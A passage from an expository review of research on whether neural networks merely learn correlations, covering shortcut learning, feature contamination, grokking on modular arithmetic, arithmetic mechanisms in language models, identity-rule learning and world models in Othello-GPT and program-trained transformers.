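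The five main models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. When animals were shown with an altered number of legs, the models were right 2% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal number. Average accuracy was 17% across all seven kinds of material, and about 11% without the optical illusions, which were yes-or-no questions. People with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96%.

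Vo and colleagues also tested two later models. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 31% accuracy and xAI's Grok 4 averaged 18%. GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time but got only 5% of the animals right. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may not hold for models from late 2026.

Information about the extra leg can be present inside a model and still have little effect on its answer. Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, with a probe, which is a small separate model trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probe could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy from the activity of the part that processes images, and with 89% accuracy from the last layer of the language part. Yet LLaVA-OneVision answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals.

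The rarity of five-legged dogs may explain this. Suppose that one dog photograph in 100,000 shows five legs, and that the visual evidence about the number of legs is wrong 5% of the time. Among 100,000 photographs, about 5,000 four-legged dogs will appear to have five legs, along with the one that really does. When a picture seems to show five legs, "four" is therefore still right about 4,999 times in 5,000. A model that answered "four" regardless of the visual evidence would have a lower loss on ordinary photographs than one that relied on it. The probe learned from 5,598 pictures in which the number of legs varied, so the visual evidence helped it predict the number.

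Some models did much better with training or prompts that encouraged counting. Moondream-2B, a small model explicitly trained to count, got 74% of the altered animals right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them rose from 10% to 61% with two labelled example pictures and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, though the hint also made the right number easier to guess. The same help raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 0.2% to only 8%, and some of its answers contradicted the labels on the examples. A general instruction to rely only on the picture raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average.

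In the open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the problem got worse with size. The Pixtral model with 12 billion weights gave the usual number in 59% of its answers, and the one with 124 billion did so in 72%. A larger model may have learned more about what is usual, and that knowledge is misleading here.

In one task, models extended a pattern they found in a picture instead of repeating one from their training data. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and asked models what was in that cell. They had invented the patterns, so the models could not have learned them from the web. Of the wrong answers, 56% gave the number that would have fit the pattern in the surrounding cells.

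### Why the easy cue wins

The training loss partly explains why networks learn shortcuts. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures. A network that gives each label a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. If it uses only the background and gives the matching label a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.20. The background therefore removes about 70% of the loss, and learning the animals' shapes can remove at most the remaining 0.20. If the background always matched, the network could bring its loss close to zero without learning the shapes, and gradient descent would then change the weights very little.

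The order of learning matters too. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, strong associations came first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give a related argument for non-linear networks. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on an input x with average μ. For a single input variable, a Taylor series gives

E[ℓ(x)] = ℓ(μ) + ½ℓ″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ℓ‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

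The averages on the right are the variance, followed by higher-order statistics. With many inputs, covariances appear alongside the variances. The fractions in front of them shrink quickly, so the simple statistics should account for most of an untrained network's loss, and the network should learn to use them first during gradient descent. Belrose and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proof.

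They tested it by training image classifiers on real pictures and testing them on artificial ones at points during training. In one test, they changed pictures of one class, such as airplanes, just enough to give them the means and covariances of another, such as trucks. A person would still see airplanes. But after about a thousand of the 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of these pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This share fell later in training.

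Another test used pictures of random noise with the same means and covariances as a real class. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like the objects, but early in training the networks assigned many of them to the class whose statistics they shared. On some datasets, some networks were for a time more accurate on pictures whose pixels were drawn independently of one another than on real photographs. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial pictures had often dropped below chance.

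The simplest statistics of language are the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs, which Belrose and colleagues proved correspond to the means and covariances of images. They generated nonsense text from these frequencies and measured the loss on it for Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. The loss fell until between step 64 and step 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The second fall probably has a different cause. Late in training, the largest model's predictions improved over the course of a passage, which suggests that it was picking up the unusual statistics from the passage itself.

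So networks do begin with the crude regularities that the critics describe, but they can go on to learn more complex ones if doing so would reduce the loss enough. A shortcut failure therefore shows what a network does when a simple cue is enough, but gives little evidence of what it can do when no simple cue is enough. Jo and Bengio's networks became far less dependent on fine detail once the training pictures made that detail unreliable. More varied training data are a common remedy, and experiments with abstract patterns show their effect more clearly than photographs can.

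For someone who uses a commercial model, this is limited comfort. Web data contain countless cheap cues, and nobody has a list of them.

### Features that predict nothing

Shortcuts do not account for every failure outside the training distribution. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks also learn features that have no correlation with the label.

Zhang and colleagues studied a simple model of the problem. Each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, whose strengths in the training data are between 0 and 1 whatever the label. In the test data, the background strengths are between −1 and 0, and the core features are unchanged. The core features are enough to classify every input perfectly, and the background offers no shortcut. They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent,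 nevertheless reaches a loss near zero on the training distribution and a high loss on the test data.

The cause is the non-linear function in the hidden units. During training, many units become active almost only for inputs of one class. For such a unit, gradient descent changes the weight on a background feature by an amount proportional to

E[z × active | own class] − E[z × active | other class],

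where "active" is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose z averages 0.5 in both classes. If the unit is always active for its own class and never for the other, the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the weight grows. In a linear network every unit passes on its input for both classes, the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the weight stays where it was. When the background strengths turn negative in the test data, they lower the input to the unit. The unit may then fall silent, and the network loses the core features that the unit was also carrying.

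The formula for the gradient predicts this, because the relevant entry of ∇f contains z multiplied by the unit's activity, and that product correlates with the label. An account based on correlations among the given variables does not predict it, because z and the label are independent.

It is harder to say how much feature contamination contributes to failures in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, an OpenAI model that handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures unusually well. The copies matched CLIP on ordinary test pictures, but on unusual versions of a standard set of photographs they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Shortcuts in CLIP's representations should have affected the original and the copies alike, so something else must have gone wrong in training the copies. Feature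 contamination is a possible cause. In several of the networks, the units responded to few classes, as the theory requires, but this does not establish that feature contamination caused the remaining gap.

If the theory carries over to large networks, removing shortcuts from the training data will not be enough. An engineer could balance the data so that cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and on sand. The ground would then not help predict the animal, but the network could still learn it along with the animal's shape, and an unfamiliar background might still affect its answer. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that training on very diverse data reduces this problem by keeping the background separate from the core features inside the network.

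## Rules that hold for items never seen in training

Networks can take shortcuts only where the training data contain simple cues that predict the answer. Researchers can design a task in which no single part of the input predicts the answer, train a network on some of the cases and check whether it gets the rest right. Such tasks test the second premise of the critics' argument, that a system with only correlations can only store or strengthen them.

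### Addition on a clock

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and after P − 1 comes 0 again. On a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 makes 2. This is the whole table for P = 5:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

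Every row and every column contains each answer exactly once, so determining the answer requires both numbers. Knowing only one number, for example that the first is 3, still leaves five equally likely answers.

Looking up a similar sum doesn't help either, because two different sums that share a number in the same position always have different answers. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, 3 + 3 = 1, and a program that reused that answer for 3 + 4 would be wrong. The only stored sum that would help is the one with the two numbers swapped, 4 + 3.

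For *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables like this one. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 comes after 2. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half of the table. It answered nearly all of the training half correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half it barely improved for 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly everything right.

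This delayed success is called "grokking". If the experimenters had stopped at 10,000 steps, they would have correctly concluded that the network had only memorised its examples so far.

The same kind of network didn't find every rule. It learned an operation that divides if y is odd and subtracts if y is even, but it never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the allotted training, even when it trained on 95% of the table. For another operation, which combines two ways of reordering five objects, the networks needed between 25% and 30% of the table to generalise in reasonable time. In that range, each percentage point less data made the median training time 40–50% longer.

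### The algorithm in the weights

High accuracy on the missing cases shows that a network has found some regularity, but not which one. To find out, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internal computations of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It got nearly all of the remaining pairs right, while memorizing the training answers and reusing them with the two numbers swapped would have covered only about 30% of those pairs.

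They found that the network turns addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number a by an angle wa, in the form of the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
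3. It compares the result with every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It does this for several frequencies, adds the results, and gives the candidate with the highest total the highest probability.

The third step works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only if c is the right answer. On the five-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 72°. The numbers 3 and 4 become 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°, or 144° after a full turn. That is the angle of 2. The scores are:

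| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(a + b − c)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency is not enough in practice, because the two best wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak at the right answer, but each has its next-highest values at different numbers. If the waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong one about 2.6.

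Neither cos(wa) nor cos(wb) correlates with cos(wc), where c is the answer, but their product does, with a coefficient of about 0.71. This product is another variable that the data did not list. Once some units compute such products even roughly, gradient descent can follow the correlation to the rule.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by altering the network. When they replaced its 113 output scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosine waves, the loss fell by about 80%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted only the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. So the network depended almost completely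 on the rotation, and the rest of what it computed made its predictions slightly worse.

They could then track the rule during training by measuring the network's accuracy with only the five frequencies and then without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the sums without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy on new sums barely changed, but its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the rotation. Accuracy on new sums improved suddenly only after that, while the network was losing the memorised answers.

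Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, probably caused the change. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than computing them by rotation, so weight decay favours the rule once the rule exists. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalise without weight decay or a similar restraint. The million-step run on division used no weight decay, but its training steps were noisier because each used only part of the data.

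Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as a "gradual amplification of structured mechanisms" in the weights. As with parity, the network amplified the rule. A network can therefore learn a procedure from examples alone and use it to answer cases it has not stored, so the second premise fails if "correlation" means statistical dependence.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found the same procedure in a network trained to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier analyses of this task had found a tangle of all frequencies and no clear algorithm, because they looked for waves with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every number except zero is a power of 2, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 4 × 3 is 2² × 2³, or 2⁵. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. When the numbers are ordered by exponent,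 the network's internal activity again shows a few clean waves. Researchers can therefore fail to find a rule inside a network because of the tools they chose.

The rotation also appears in a network that works with images instead of symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to draw the answer to a sum of two pictured numbers. The generator also grokked, and its internal activity followed the same trigonometric identities.

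### Sums in language models

Commercial language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, rather than by training on a table of sums until they grok. Two detailed studies of how they do it reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for nearly full performance. Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers within a certain range.

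Several patterns of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results between 140 and 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into such types and then switched types off. On prompts that fitted a type's pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. The remaining types could often make up for the missing one. When the researchers instead chose the units relevant to one sum, switching off 25 per layer brought the accuracy of the model Pythia close to zero. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it is neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list.

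Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found rotations in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, and in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number from 0 to 99 partly by its position on a line, which gives its size, and partly by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 gives whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination of a line and circles a helix. In GPT-J, a few attention heads (parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another) bring the helices of the two numbers being added to the last token. The next layers combine them into the helix of the sum, and the final layers turn this into an answer.

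To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a + b and recorded its activity at the token for a. Then they ran it on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the activity for a′ with the recorded activity, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. With the recorded activity, it rose by up to 8.34. With a reconstruction from the helix formula, which has only nine components, it rose by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a formula of the same size made of powers of a.

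The two accounts overlap more than you would expect from their titles. A unit that responds to even results could be using the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 could be combining slower components. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of the most important units in GPT-J, and the model kept about three quarters of its performance when they replaced the actual inputs with the fitted ones. It is still unclear whether the model first computes a representation of the sum, to which the units then respond, or produces the answer only by adding up the units' partial contributions. The transplants support the first view for GPT-J. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, so that model may also use other methods.

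GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 right, making mistakes that an exact algorithm would not, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. These scores alone are weak evidence of generalisation, since the web probably contains most of these sums. The evidence against simple storage comes from inside the models. Nikankin's result is the more favourable to the critics, because a collection of partial regularities is closer to what they expect than a rule is. But it still differs from their strong reading, in which a network has only pairwise associations or copied passages.

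### Infants and unfamiliar syllables

In the modular addition experiments, only the pairs were new. Each of the 113 numbers occurred in training dozens of times, which is how the network learned its angles. A 114th symbol would have had no angle. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of neural networks, has long argued that the networks fail on such unseen items while people succeed.

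His best-known evidence comes from babies. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants about two minutes of artificial speech. One group heard three-syllable sentences with the pattern ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na", and another heard the pattern ABA. Then all the infants heard sentences made of new syllables, half in each pattern, such as "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo". Of the 16 infants, 15 preferred the sentences whose pattern differed from the one in training. They could not have done this by remembering which syllables go together, because they had heard none of the test syllables during training.

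In a further experiment, the new syllables differed only in phonetic features that had stayed the same throughout training, and both patterns contained a doubled syllable. Marcus concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules about placeholders, such as "the first item X is the same as the third item Y". The psychologists who answered Putnam in 1999 were responding to this experiment. They argued that overlap in learned internal representations could explain the result without such rules. A replication attempt published in 2022 found no difference in looking time between the two patterns, which makes this famous finding less secure.

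Marcus's argument about networks doesn't depend on the results from babies. In a task he introduced in 1998, the learner sees a binary number and has to repeat it. The training numbers are all even, so they end in 0, and the test numbers are odd. People who have copied 1010 and 0110 have no trouble copying 0111, but an ordinary network with a separate input for each digit usually fails.

This happens because gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its input. If the last digit is always 0 in training, the weights leading from it stay at their random starting values. The target output for the last digit is also 0 in every example. Learning to copy the other three digits does not teach the network to copy the fourth, because each position has separate weights.

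*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) examines this task and disputes the general conclusion. People naturally apply the same copying operation to all positions. A standard network has no such preference, but an engineer can change the architecture to give it one.

### A theorem about identical letters

In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) formalized Marcus's point as a theorem. Most people who learn that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad will say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z appeared in the examples.

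Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the data with every word transformed and the ratings unchanged. Suppose that two conditions hold:

- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming both the training words and the test word makes no difference to the rating.
- τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the training data as they were.

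Then

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first equality follows from the second condition, and the second equality follows from the first condition. Let τ exchange Y and Z whenever they are the second letter of a word. The training data contain neither letter, so τ leaves the data unchanged. But τ turns the good word YY into the bad word YZ, so the learner must give both words the same rating.

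Whether the first condition holds depends on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot coding, each letter in each position has its own input, which is 1 if the letter is there and 0 otherwise, so swapping two letters only swaps two inputs. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that if the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every input, the ratings of YY and YZ have the same probability distribution over random starts, so any difference between them is due to chance.

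They also trained networks on the 24 double letters from AA to XX and 48 mismatched pairs, 40 times for each way of coding letters. With one-hot coding, the networks' ratings of words made from Y and Z showed no sensible pattern. Another coding represented each letter by activating a random 3 of 26 inputs, so letters shared some inputs. With this coding, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though they were far from perfect at telling them apart.

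The theorem is correct and supports Marcus, but it applies to any learner that meets its conditions, including one that doesn't use correlations. To learn the rule, a learner has to violate one of those conditions. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), an earlier form of the argument, lists some ways to do this, such as adding a copying operation, giving identical neighbours a special code, or using the same weights in different places.

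A language model looks up tokens at every position in the same table of weights, so a token gets the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The two halves of YY therefore enter the model as identical lists, and the halves of YZ as different ones, even if training never updated the entries for Y and Z. Swapping the letters in the second position alone now changes whether the lists match, so the proof doesn't apply. This doesn't settle whether such a model learns to compare the lists.

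### Roles in place of words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama 3 70B works out an abstract rule from examples in its prompt. They found three kinds of attention head at successive depths. For example, the model should continue the prompt "cup pen pen, hat dog" with "dog". Symbol abstraction heads in the early layers replace the words with roles, according to which words are the same, so "cup pen pen" becomes A B B. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles and predict that the next item is a B. Retrieval heads in the later layers then retrieve the word that has role B in the second group, which is "dog".

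This is close to the rule about placeholders that Marcus attributed to infants, but a network learned it when trained by gradient descent to predict text, without anyone building it in. It also doesn't fit the description of language models as stitching together word sequences, because the same heads work whatever the words are.

Llama's training text is too large and varied to show where such a mechanism comes from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the data. Each five-token prompt had a complete example, such as A₁ B₁ B₁, followed by the first two tokens of a new case, A₂ B₂. The network had to supply the sixth token, which is A₂ under the ABA rule and B₂ under the ABB rule. For every prompt, they drew four different tokens at random.

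To test whether the network represented roles separately from tokens, they tried to change a role without changing any token. They averaged the network's activity at the third token separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, then took the difference. Adding this difference to the activity in a new ABA prompt should make the network behave as if the third token had been a B, and so complete the prompt by the wrong rule. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens. An average over many tokens can have this effect only if the network represents a role in much the same way for all of them.

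The flip rates below come from the moment when the networks first became accurate.

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more, two rules | close to 100% |

The flip rate also rose with the number of training examples, from near zero with 200 to 100% with 100,000. But the networks trained on few examples also failed on new prompts, so they had simply memorised their training data. The networks trained on 100 tokens and two rules are more interesting because they handled new prompts well with almost no sign of shared roles.

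Li and Webb attribute this to first-order statistics, or what single tokens predict, but single tokens predict nothing in these data because the program filled the roles at random. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the network learned a separate comparison for each token, such as "if the third token is number 17, check whether the second one was too". This would be practical with 100 tokens but wasteful with 10,000.

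In another experiment, single tokens did have predictive value, because some appeared only as A during training and others only as B. If every token has a fixed role, a network can ignore the relation between tokens and use only the third one, answering with the fourth token if the third is an A token and with the fifth if it is a B token. As the share of fixed-role tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to perfect.

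Li and Webb then swapped the roles at test time, so that the A tokens appeared only as B and the B tokens only as A. The strong reading calls for this kind of test, because the shortcut now always gives the wrong answer while the rule still works. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed. Networks trained with a large vocabulary applied the rule correctly, even when each token had appeared in only one role during training.

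However, these tokens had all occurred in training in some role, so the test is easier than the one Marcus set for the infants. It shows that a rule can carry over to a familiar item in an unfamiliar role. For an entirely new token, the network would have to work with a list of numbers that training had never adjusted.

### Variety and the choice between solutions

When Li and Webb kept training the 50- and 100-token networks long after they had become accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. This resembles grokking, except that accuracy on new prompts was already high before the rise. The rise also occurred without weight decay, although the training did use dropout, which randomly silences some units and can also constrain what a network learns.

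A larger network does not always learn the rule first. With 50 tokens, the standard network of 12 layers and 86 million weights had a flip rate of 0% when it became accurate, and needed about 6.5 times as many steps to develop shared roles. A network with 2 layers and about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate, though it took longer to learn the task, apparently because it lacked the capacity for the piecemeal solution.

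The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, features of the transformer that might seem necessary for handling roles, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. They also trained a plain network with four hidden layers and no attention, the general type that Marcus had criticised. With 10,000 tokens, it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. The conditions under which it did well or badly on the reversed-role test were similar to the transformer's.

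This result is consistent with the theorem about identical letters, because the plain network looked up every token in one shared table and so didn't meet the theorem's first condition. Marcus's objection holds for networks with separate, unrelated inputs for each item in each position, and adding layers would not help them. If a network uses the same representation for an item in every position, whether it learns the rule seems to depend on how varied its training data is.

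Li and Webb found the same dependence in a second task, where the network had to recall which property belonged to which name. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall", the correct answer to the prompt "Bob" is "tall", though the experiment used arbitrary tokens for the names and properties. The transformer gave both members of a pair the same internal label. When Li and Webb exchanged the labels, it answered with the other pair's property in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger vocabularies.

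The small transformers share only part of Llama's mechanism. They developed the heads that turn tokens into roles, but not the other two kinds, and they applied the rule to the new case differently. How the plain network applies the rule is unknown.

Still, the experiments suggest why the same kind of model can appear to repeat associations on one task and follow a rule on another. When the training data has little variety, a model can lower its loss by learning associations with particular tokens, and has no further incentive to learn a rule. More variety means more separate associations to learn, until one rule for all tokens is easier to learn. In the sentence-form experiment on OLMo 2, each kind of fact appeared in a single grammatical form, much as each token here appeared in a single role, and the models relied on the form. Ordinary text uses most common words in many roles, which may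 be how Llama developed its symbol heads. Variety does not always lead to a rule, though, since the networks trained on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y learned nothing about the rest.

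## World models learned from sequences

The networks in the previous section learned fixed rules for combining their input symbols. In a board game or a taxi ride, the correct next move or turn also depends on the current position, which changes at every step and which the training text may never describe. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world. Researchers can test this claim on sequences from a small world whose rules they know exactly.

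### Three grades of evidence

A world model, as defined earlier, represents the state and rules of the process that produced the data. The state is the information about the past needed to work out what can happen next. Formally, a function φ assigns a state φ(x) to every sequence x, and the possible continuations depend only on φ(x). Different sequences can lead to the same state, as when two routes end at the same street corner.

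*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the idea with a story about a crow. Two people play the board game Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board. It starts calling out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. The players then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the position on their board.

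The seeds suggest that the crow is keeping track of the game. The case would be stronger if moving a seed changed the crow's next call, and stronger still if the crow could use the seeds for something else, such as showing who is ahead. For networks, the corresponding grades of evidence are:

1. A probe can read the state from the network's internal activity.
2. Changing the represented state changes the output as the rules require.
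3. The network can use the state for new tasks in the same world.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so working out the board position from a list of moves takes some effort.

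In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so the data did not show which squares are neighbours or even that there is a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, made illegal predictions 5% of the time.

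To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out recall of whole games. Li and colleagues point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the removed games share some positions with the remaining ones. This makes the test less strict, but the network is given only moves, not positions, and would have to learn that two lists of moves lead to the same board.

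They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, which had a non-linear layer, was wrong on 1.7% of squares. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25%. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on 47%, so even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

For the second grade of evidence, the researchers adjusted the network's activity by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then let the computation continue. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted both the missing moves and the illegal ones. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

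In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board. The network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. These positions could not have appeared in any training game, so the network could not have copied what came next. This is strong evidence against the view that networks only store and replay sequences.

Earlier linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates that never fell below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. This makes sense because the same rule then works for both players. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black, white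 and empty.

The difference comes from the product rule in the section on correlation. Each disc can be labeled +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn can be labeled +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black if the product of the two labels is +1 and white if it is −1. No weighted sum can compute a product, so a linear probe could recover the board only when discs were labeled by whether they belonged to the player to move, even though the information about their color was in the network all along.

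It also makes editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a single vector to the activity x in each layer:

x ← x + αv,

where v is the direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the size of the change. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as gradient descent did.

The finding holds for several network designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello network.

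Othello networks keep track of the board's 64 squares even though training scores them only on the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one. In myopic training, as usually defined, errors on later moves do not affect what the network computes at earlier ones. The myopic network represented the board much less accurately and predicted moves less well. This fits the idea that networks represent the board partly because it is useful for later predictions. But myopic training was also much less stable, so the network may have represented the board poorly just because it was poorly trained.

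### What the probe contributes

A list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any complete record of the moves, even if the network had never done so. Comparing a trained network with a random one only partly addresses this problem, because training might organize the record better without making the network compute the board.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which the probe also has to learn random answers. A probe that can learn those is so powerful that its success on the real answers is unimpressive. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) developed another control, for sequences whose parts have a meaning.

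Researchers trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steered a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, but none of the grids in between. After training, the network wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

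Bender and Koller had accepted that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests, and this network had not been equipped to do that.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's internal activity after each command it wrote. They then changed what the commands meant. In the "flip" version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, "turn right" makes the robot move forward, "move" makes it turn left, and the other commands change too. They worked out the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes to read it from the same internal activity. If this activity recorded only the commands and the probe interpreted them, a new probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the original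 probe learned the old ones.

| Accuracy of the probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Non-linear, smaller | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Non-linear, larger | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

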